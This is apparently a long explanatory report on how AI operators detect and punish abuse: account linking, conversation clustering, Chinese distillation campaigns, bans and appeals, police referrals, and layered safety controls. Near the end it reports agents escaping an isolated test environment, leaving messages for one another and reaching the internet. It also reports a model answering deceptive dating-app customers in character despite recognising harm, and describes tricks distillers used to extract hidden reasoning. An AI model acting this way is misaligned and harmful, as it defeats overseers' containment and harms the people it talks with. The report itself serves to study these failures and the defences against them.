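Suppose the odds that two random accounts belong to one operation are one to a million. If 30% of related pairs share a network address but only one unrelated pair in 1,000 does, a shared address multiplies the odds by 300, which raises the probability to only 0.03%. If the accounts also share an unusual prompt, found in half of related pairs and one in 100,000 unrelated pairs, that multiplies the odds by another 50,000, to 15 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

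This calculation treats the two matches as independent, which they often aren't. Colleagues in one office, for example, may share both an address and a company prompt. A single false link can also join two large groups of accounts. Even a correct link may lead to a reseller rather than its customers. Anthropic found that some accounts used by the Chinese company Alibaba also carried requests from two other companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

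Stolen API keys make linking even harder. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude through stolen keys for a month to attack European political parties and media. The attacker's software rotated the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. An operator that judged a whole account by the attacker's requests would have punished the key's owner, who was a victim of the theft.

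After linking the accounts and summarising their conversations, the operator must decide which groups its investigators should examine first. One way is to multiply the probability of abuse by the likely harm, then divide by the hours needed to check. A spam network with a 90% chance of causing $10,000 of harm, which takes two hours to check, scores $4,500 an hour. A suspected fraud with a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm, which takes 20 hours, scores $5,000 an hour, so it is examined first. Investigators then work out what the users were doing and, where the evidence allows, who they are. As explained earlier, most alarms about rare abuse are false, so it is important that a person checks before the operator bans anyone.

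### Grouping conversations without reading them

An operator can't search for a kind of abuse it hasn't thought of. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) instead groups conversations by what they have in common. It was designed to let analysts study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations.

A model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Another program turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. It picks a set of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

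A model then names and describes each group, again without private details. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, then runs a final check for remaining private information. The analyst might learn that 3,000 conversations were about fake product reviews, but not which users had those conversations.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Their coordinated activity broke the rules, although no single conversation did.

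The minimum group size protects privacy but also hides small operations. If a group must include at least 50 accounts, an operation with 20 will not appear unless its conversations resemble those of other people. Enforcement also requires tracing a group back to its accounts, which an anonymous overview is meant to prevent.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* therefore describes two tools. One groups conversations by topic to measure use. The other is the system of summaries described earlier, which keeps the connection to each account. Both depend on accurate summaries. A summary could mention "protein design" but omit the toxin, which is the important fact, and an attacker could include text in the conversation that misleads the summarising model.

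Grouping activity by project can also show that suspicious-looking work is mostly harmless. In a review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses.

### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

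That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, and a coding agent can make hundreds of calls in one task. Under the late-2026 limits described earlier, even Anthropic's Start tier allows 4,000 requests a minute, so an account could send 670 short requests in about ten seconds. Any cap low enough to stop these accounts would have stopped ordinary developers too. The average also differed between campaigns. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 exchanges per account.

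Anthropic's September report gives enough detail about four later campaigns to estimate daily use.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | One day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | About 6 |

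The Moonshot accounts sent fewer requests than many people send in an hour of chatting with Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot was forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude, so the content also looked like ordinary use.

Resellers made the February campaigns harder to find. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers' proxy services, which relay requests through accounts elsewhere. One proxy network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

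Coordination between accounts revealed the campaigns. The DeepSeek accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, which suggested that someone was dividing a single stream of work among them. Anthropic also describes prompts in which users asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is harmless, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

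Anthropic then used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request, to identify the companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

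These are Anthropic's accusations, and its February announcement includes neither the underlying metadata nor a response from the three companies. Anthropic competes with them and cites the campaigns as a reason for export controls on chips. The US agencies made similar accusations in September against six Chinese companies, including these three, though they may have relied partly on evidence from American AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported the accusations alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models.

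The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the Chinese models gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse, and that using those answers well is itself a research problem.

### What Anthropic changed

After the February campaigns, Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most, and shared technical signs of the campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers. It later began trying to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it could act against them as a group. Users who show signs of reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country may have to prove their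 identity.

Other changes make the answers less useful to copy. Distillers want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, so Anthropic now provides only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own test, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries therefore reduce what a distiller gains but leave much of it.

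Some distillers recovered the full reasoning by saving an encrypted reference to it, opening a new session and asking Claude to turn the reference back into text. Others edited the earlier conversation to make Claude reveal it. For its newest models, Anthropic now prevents API accounts created after August 31, 2026 from making such edits. It also imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract the reasoning. Since September 24, it has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, so failed attempts are no longer free.

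Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests these methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to the amount of reasoning text extracted. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the figure would miss a distiller using an unknown method. The drop could also partly reflect distillers moving elsewhere. Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards weakened its attacks, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

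The defences also burden honest customers. Some developers have to update their software, and a false-alarm rate just under 0.1% would wrongly block almost 1,000 of every million legitimate requests, which the customers would have to pay for. 许 also reports that Anthropic has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose requests amounted to trillions of tokens. The prospect of losing such revenue gives a company that needs the money a reason to look less carefully for abuse.

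### What threat reports can and can't show

The dating apps are one of the better-documented criminal cases of 2026. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 36 a day for each persona. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow customers on social media, which made the apps seem genuine. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for example when a customer disclosed a serious illness, but still answered in character.

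Anthropic does not say how it first noticed the studio or how long the apps had been running. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often disrupt. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including its employees' accounts, and alerted other AI companies whose models the studio used. It also told Apple and Google how the apps hid their payment system during app store reviews. Anthropic does not report whether the apps closed or continued with another model.

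OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which banning an account had a limited effect on the operation its user was part of. The user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI banned the account, but the wider operation apparently involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and AI models running on the group's own computers.

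Estimates of harm in such reports are often weak because they rely on what the criminals wrote. For example, OpenAI banned a network that used a fake dating agency to defraud men in Indonesia. The network's messages suggested it was dealing with hundreds of victims at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and scammers may exaggerate their results to impress a manager.

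Threat reports also can't show how common abuse is. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and no operator can describe abuse it hasn't found. A longer list of cases could mean more abuse, better detection or a larger investigation team. OpenAI started investigating one Russian influence operation in Africa after a lead from Meta, and without that lead its report might not have included the operation.

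An operator could estimate how much abuse it misses by comparing the results of two independent detection methods. Suppose it finds 60 fraudulent networks through payment records and 40 through repeated prompts, with 20 networks on both lists. Half of the networks found through prompts were also found through payment records, so payment records probably expose about half of all networks, which would make the total about 120. The two methods together found 80, leaving about 40 undetected. The estimate is too low if some networks are good at hiding from both methods. The operator could also have its own staff run imitation campaigns and count how many its investigators find.

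### Where an operator can't look

When a customer's contract rules out keeping data, a filter can still check each exchange as it happens, but investigators can't later compare it with others. Anthropic reports that researchers associated with adversarial states have abused such agreements, as well as using relays and switching between models. An operator could count how often each account triggers the filter without storing the text. This would reveal repeated attempts to get forbidden help, but not a project made up of harmless-looking steps.

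Cloud companies and other resellers may each have only part of a campaign's traffic. The US agencies warn that some services offering access to many models automatically obscure information about their users, and that distillers automatically switch to another route when one is blocked. The agencies therefore want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare their records.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no central operator to detect abuse. A company that offers such a model as a service can monitor its own customers, but nobody has a log of what people do with copies on their own machines. Better detection at one company may therefore move some abuse to copies that nobody monitors.

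Banned users can also return under new accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, but Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used software to pass them on exchanges and online marketplaces.

Fast detection can still make abuse more expensive. If a fraudulent account costs $5 and lasts for 670 exchanges, it adds about 0.7 cents to the cost of each exchange. If the operator bans it after 67, it adds about 7 cents. 许 reports that Anthropic banned some distillers' accounts less than two hours after their attacks began. For an operation that needs millions of exchanges, the extra cost may matter more than whether it can eventually return, but someone who needs only ten answers would hardly notice it.

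### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and conflicts at work, and companies give them confidential code. An operator has to scan everyone's conversations to find a few abusers, and a false alarm can lead a stranger to read an innocent person's messages. Stored conversations can also leak, or a court can demand them. People who know someone may be watching may avoid asking for help they need.

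Anthropic's September report shows how much investigators can learn. When Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic obtained information about people who thought they were using another company's model and had probably never agreed to Anthropic's terms. The report describes an engineer's work for a Chinese state-owned company and surveillance footage of one targeted person.

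Scanning can also expand beyond its original purpose. Anthropic argues that AI companies will gain information about threats that even governments lack, and that researchers sometimes disclose secrets useful for defence. It presents this as a public benefit, but users who accept scanning to prevent fraud haven't necessarily agreed to help gather intelligence.

An operator can limit how many conversations people read by having models summarise them, remove private details and send only the most suspicious cases to investigators. This works well for studying general patterns of use. It protects privacy less when the operator wants to stop someone, because the operator then has to identify the account and usually examine the original messages to avoid punishing an innocent user.

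Operators can also rely more on metadata, which does not directly reveal what a user wrote. Shared payments and synchronised timing helped expose the DeepSeek campaign. But metadata also let Anthropic identify individual researchers, so collecting it still affects privacy.

Supporters of scanning can point to the people it protects, such as the 25,000 people on the dating apps who were confiding in personas that a company had built to deceive them. Those people had an interest in privacy too. A filter that checks one exchange at a time would not have revealed the scheme. Anthropic also argues that it must retain some data to offer advanced biology help safely, because a filter can't reliably determine a researcher's intent.

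This argument is strongest for serious harms that develop over many conversations, and it doesn't justify keeping all conversations indefinitely. An operator could delete unflagged conversations after a short period, record every time an employee opens one and forbid other uses of the data. It could also publish how many conversations its staff read and how many turned out to be innocent, so that users could judge how much privacy they lose for each case of abuse the operator stops.

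## Bans, appeals and reports to the police

An operator that finds a suspicious account can warn the user, restrict the account or ban it, and in a few cases it also tells the police. Mistakes at this stage do much more harm than wrongly blocking a prompt. A wrongful ban can destroy weeks of work, and a mistaken report can lead to an arrest.

### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles signs of planned violence in ChatGPT. Software flags a conversation or account, and trained reviewers examine the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation.

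| Step | Who decides at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Flag a conversation or account | Software |
| End a chat in which the user fixates on violence | Software |
| Dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case | Trained reviewers |
| Alert a parent to a teenager's acute distress | Software and trained reviewers |
| Assess the risk of serious violence | Investigators, with mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases |
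| Notify the police | OpenAI, if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people |
| Confirm or reverse a ban after an appeal | OpenAI |

Ending a chat is a new step that OpenAI announced in October 2026. If ChatGPT ends several of a user's chats because of violence, OpenAI may also temporarily pause the account, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also lists warnings and suspensions as alternatives to a ban. A warning can be enough for someone who didn't know the rule, but a criminal who receives one learns that the operator has noticed them.

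When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Finding those accounts depends on the kind of matching described earlier, so a mistaken match can get a colleague or housemate banned too.

Some alerts go to people who know the user. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may tell them about possible acute distress. Since July 2026, it has also alerted them if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Adults can choose a friend or relative for OpenAI to notify (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). These alerts help only if someone has set them up and the software recognises the danger. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found failures in the alerts for teenagers.

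### Anthropic's bans and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The counts below come from four editions of the company's Transparency Hub, dated February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
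| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The Hub doesn't explain the jump in bans or break them down by reason. The distillation campaigns account for little of the jump, since the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February equal 0.2% of the total. Bulk registration by spammers and resellers could account for much more.

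Anthropic bans accounts for harmful use, but also to enforce its terms of service and its list of supported countries. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports complaints from users that they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. A passport shows citizenship, not where someone lives, so a rule based on it could also exclude Russians who have emigrated.

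Some bans may not depend on anything the user wrote. 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a highly critical Chinese article, mentions an account that Anthropic banned 15 minutes after registration, before its owner had sent a message. If that is accurate, Anthropic must have based the decision on details such as the payment method or network address.

Enforcement also costs Anthropic money. In a filing for its planned share sale, the company estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

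### Why reversals don't measure wrongful bans

Neither 10.6% nor 0.37% measures the share of bans that were mistakes. The first figure covers only people who appealed. Someone who did nothing wrong is probably more likely to appeal than a spammer with many other accounts, so appeals should contain a higher share of mistakes than bans in general. The second figure counts every ban without a successful appeal as correct, although an innocent user may give up or never learn that an appeal is possible.

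Both figures also depend on how well Anthropic judges the appeals. A reviewer who rejects almost everything produces a low reversal rate however many bans were wrong. Two very different error rates could lead to the same 42,000 reversals:

| | If 1% of bans were wrong | If 10% of bans were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 114,000 | 1,140,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 57,000 (50%) | 228,000 (20%) |
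| Successful appeals | 42,000 (74% of those) | 42,000 (18% of those) |
| Wrongful bans that remain | 72,000 | 1,098,000 |

This example uses assumed appeal and success rates and treats every reversal as correct. The published counts have smaller problems, since one person can appeal several times and an appeal in January may concern a ban from December.

For the same reasons, the rise in reversals per appeal from 3.3% to 10.6% is hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising mistakes. The Chinese article treats the low success rate as proof that appeals are almost useless, and assumes that most people who appealed were genuine heavy users. But fraudsters can appeal too, and a good process would reject their appeals.

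Independent reviewers could estimate the share of bans that are wrongful by re-examining a random sample. If they found 20 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. They would need the evidence behind each ban, not only the conversations.

### Reasons and the right to appeal

Banned users complain about the lack of an explanation as well as the ban itself. A user who doesn't know the accusation can't show that it rests on a mistake. 凤凰网 describes a developer whose paid Claude account stopped working on October 3 without warning. Anthropic rejected the first appeal with a general reference to its usage policy and answered a second by saying the decision was final. Another developer said a team had lost two weeks of work stored in more than ten projects. These reports come from the users themselves, and some of the bans may have been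 justified.

Operators have a reason to be vague about why they banned an account, because a precise explanation can show an attacker what to change. If a company tells a spammer which shared payment card exposed 50 accounts, the spammer will probably use 50 different cards next time. The company could name the broken rule and the conduct that broke it without revealing how it detected that conduct.

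Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service (one that stores material its users provide) must give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it suspends or closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must include the relevant facts, the legal or contractual basis, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. The duty doesn't cover deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, which includes most spam.

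Articles 20 and 21 of the Act set rules on appeals for online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not leave the decision to software alone. A user who loses can go to court or take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. Small companies are generally exempt from these rules.

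It is less clear how far these rights apply to chatbots. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act. A private conversation with a model may not count as content spread to the public, so a banned European user might have a right to reasons for the ban but not to the full complaints procedure.

### Reports of child sexual abuse

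Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common than reports of planned violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The center passes the reports on to the police. US law requires companies to report such material once they know of it, so the operator only has to decide whether an image qualifies.

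Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the same period. About 84% came from matching uploads to known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet in any database, and 193 concerned conduct such as grooming or trafficking. The companies have different numbers of users and may search in different ways, so OpenAI's larger total doesn't show that abuse is more common on its products.

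The reports have also increased quickly. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, before it switched to counting reports. Some of the later growth comes from the classifier. Its flags need more careful checking than matches do, because a match is to an image that someone has already confirmed as illegal, while the classifier might flag a photograph that a parent took for a doctor.

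Planned violence is harder to judge than abuse images, because writing about an attack usually isn't a crime, while possessing an abuse image is. The same words could also come from a novelist, a frightened student or someone choosing a target.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for violating the company's rules. Human reviewers then considered whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it because the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. In February 2026, the user carried out the killings in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada.

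This description comes from a letter by O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary also discloses that the ban had not kept the killer off ChatGPT, because OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return missed a second account. The company found that account only after the killer's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

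Banning a dangerous user without reporting them to the police can reduce what others know about that person. The operator no longer receives messages from the account, and the police don't know there was anything to investigate. If the user moves to another company's model, they start with no record there.

A later investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, covered by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, found that the killer had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. According to the same article, the model gave advice on how to maximise casualties, so its trained refusals failed as well. Davis (2026), in the news podcast *OpenAI Staff Urged Police Referral Months Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, reports that employees wanted to alert the police but the company's leaders held back. O'Leary's letter mentions no such disagreement.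 If there was one, the reviewers had recognised the danger, and the failure lay with whoever made the final decision.

### How the threshold for telling the police changed

Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* quotes the test OpenAI published in August 2025, which was whether a case involved an "imminent threat of serious physical harm" to others. OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk, but it now requires less evidence of one. Its reviewers can refer a user to the police even if the user hasn't mentioned all three of a target, a method and a time. This matters because someone planning an attack has no need to tell a chatbot all of them.

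O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account from June 2025 if it discovered the account under the new criteria. This is weak evidence that the criteria work, because the company already knew what the user had gone on to do. A better test would be to mix the old case with other banned accounts and ask reviewers who didn't recognise it which accounts they would report.

According to the letter, OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts several months earlier. The letter doesn't mention applying the new criteria to accounts the company had already banned. That would have been a natural step, since reviewers had already judged that those users broke the rules. It might have led OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police, depending on when the new criteria were ready.

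OpenAI also promised the Canadian government a direct point of contact for the police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. The thresholds matter because reviewers can't refer a conversation to the police if the software never flags it.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. It also did not say which countries received them or how many conversations or users they came from. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is a large increase or whether most of the referrals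 concerned real threats.

OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests. On a rough comparison, it now appears to send cases to the police on its own initiative more often than governments ask it for content.

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news stories, one about cyberstalking in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer. The authorities accuse the farmer of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest around June 20, so OpenAI probably made this referral before the quarter it was reporting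 on.

The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked evidence that could help either side. Replies can show that the model turned a user's vague complaint into a plan, which would make the user look less determined, or that the user kept returning to the subject after being refused, which would make the user look more determined.

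OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of bans. The most useful figures would be how many flagged cases people reviewed, how many they referred to the police and how many of those the police considered credible. The company could also use news reports and court records to count the known cases in which a user it had banned but not referred later committed violence.

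### What reviewers have time to read

What happens after a conversation is flagged depends on whether people have time to read it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said in 2025 that a small team reviews threats to others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a "tiny group" responsible for millions of messages can't keep up with the disturbing content.

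A backlog of flagged conversations can grow quickly. Suppose software flags 10,000 conversations a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each. Reading them all would take about 210 people working eight hours a day. A team of 20 could read 960 a day, so after one week more than 63,000 would be waiting, and a conversation added to the back of the queue would wait over two months.

Any operator would have software rank threats so that people see the most urgent first, rather than strictly in order of arrival. But some conversations will then rank too low for a person ever to read them, and a threat with a low score can wait as long as it would have without the ranking.

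Bans raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 come to about 63,000 a day. Five minutes of human review for each would take about 650 people working every day, so software probably makes most of these decisions alone. Reviewing Anthropic's 2,200 appeals a day, at 15 minutes each, would take only about 70 people. A company that can't have a person check every ban can still have one check every appeal, though that would have covered at most 3.5% of Anthropic's bans.

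Operators also have to choose what their reviewers look for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. As a result, the company did not notice how many conversations showed these signs.

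### Too few reports or too many

An operator that reports too little may withhold the only warning of an attack. Tumbler Ridge is the clearest example, although nobody can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the killings eight months later. The police might have found no crime and closed the case, or they might have connected the report with other information about the same person.

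Reporting more people brings police attention to many who would never have hurt anyone. People write to chatbots about violence when they are angry or afraid, or for a story, and real attackers are so rare that even a careful reviewer will mostly refer harmless people. A police visit can frighten a family or lead to someone losing their job, and some visits turn violent.

Relaxing the criteria for reporting users to the police usually adds weaker cases than the ones already reported. Suppose 20 of 200 referrals concern people who would otherwise have attacked someone, and looser criteria add another 200 referrals, of which five concern such people. The police would then investigate 195 more harmless people to reach five more dangerous ones. Many people would accept that to stop five shootings, but they might not if the five people had threatened to punch someone.

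That calculation leaves out people who stop asking for help. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* says some users are already nervous that their conversations could become evidence in court, but it doesn't show how many people change what they write as a result. If someone with violent thoughts stays silent out of fear of the police, they never get a reply that might have calmed them or sent them to a doctor, and the operator gets no warning.

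OpenAI tries to limit this effect by reserving police referrals for threats to other people. It directs users who may harm themselves to crisis lines and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. An alert to a parent or chosen contact is less intimidating than a police visit, but it can be dangerous if the user fears that person.

EU law leaves companies less discretion. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The danger doesn't have to be imminent, so where the article applies to a chatbot, an operator that waits for signs of an imminent attack could report too late.

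## Running the controls together

A second control adds protection only if it stops something the first one misses. For example, if a filter misses 5% of harmful items, an approval gate misses 20%, and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful items get past both. If the gate instead misses everything the filter misses, 5% get past both, and the gate adds delay but no protection.

### Why two controls miss the same things

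Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula in which *p* and *q* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors:

share missed by both = *p* × *q* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

For miss rates of 5% and 20%, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 2.7%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often pairs of controls missed the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a gate should block. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as reviewer missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. When two language models that each missed 10.5% were paired, 5.2% of the actions got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors.

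Using models from different companies barely helped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, so the overlap may grow as models improve. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about as much as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

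Some of this overlap comes from the items, because a command whose harm is well hidden is hard for any model to recognise. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explains, and estimates range from 32% to 62%.

Yang's result also does not prove that rules and models always fail separately. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in areas they were not written to cover, such as cloud services. Nobody in the test was trying to evade the rules, and an attacker who knows them can write a command that matches none.

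Controls can also fail together because they depend on the same equipment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026. A weakness in one service, which supplied software packages, let agents get past both the barrier between them and the barrier to the internet. They left messages for one another in the service and reached the internet through it.

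*SAGE* (2026), a proposed safety framework, shows why adding more controls can't fix a failure they all share. If a shared server fails 0.5% of the time and every control lets items through during the failure, the joint miss rate is at least 0.5%, however many controls use that server.

Missing context has the same effect. If a courier's records wrongly list a parcel as lost, the agent, an automated reviewer and an employee who rely on those records will all approve the refund. A designer can reduce the overlap by giving each control different information, using fixed rules alongside models, and running the controls on separate systems. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright and let auto mode judge the rest. Gusto sends agents' requests through a separate program that inspects prompts and restricts tools.

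Improving one control doesn't necessarily improve the combination. In Yang's test, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But when the original rules were already combined with any three of the four models, the extra rules caught nothing more.

### False alarms add up

If any one control can stop an item, each control adds false alarms. Five controls that each wrongly stop 1% of harmless items will together stop 4.9% of them if their errors are independent. Overlapping errors lower the total, because two false alarms on the same item stop only one item. The total can also be higher than the separate rates suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-part defence refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from measurements of the separate parts.

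An operator could instead block an item only when two controls both flag it. This reduces false alarms, but a harmful item now gets through if either control misses it. If their errors are independent, the filter and gate in the opening example would together miss 24% of harmful items.

A second check can also sort the cases that a first check flags. *SIRF* (2026) describes a live risk-control system that rechecks users flagged by a simpler model. It escalates about 10% of the flagged cases, releases those that look clearly harmless and leaves the existing restrictions on the rest. The good cases it releases equal about 20% of the simpler model's false alarms.

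### One retail agent, one mistake and one fraud

In this example, a shop's agent handles 240 refund requests a day, around the clock. The average refund is $30, so refunds total about $300 an hour, and 5% of them exceed $100. The table shows the shop's settings and what each does in two cases: a mistaken $400 refund, and a fraud in which 40 accounts each claim $60.

| Control | Setting | Mistaken refund | Organised fraud |
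|---|---|---|---|
| Message filter | Holds messages that try to give the agent hidden instructions | Passes | Passes |
| Hourly cap | Allows $1,000 in refunds without approval | Passes | Passes if the claims are spread out |
| Approval gate | Sends refunds above $100 to an employee | Stops it | Passes |
| Log | Records the order, amount, card, address and approver | Helps staff find it later | Shows which accounts share an address |
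| Linked-account review | Runs at midnight and holds refunds if five related accounts claim within a week | Finds nothing | Stops the last 20 claims |

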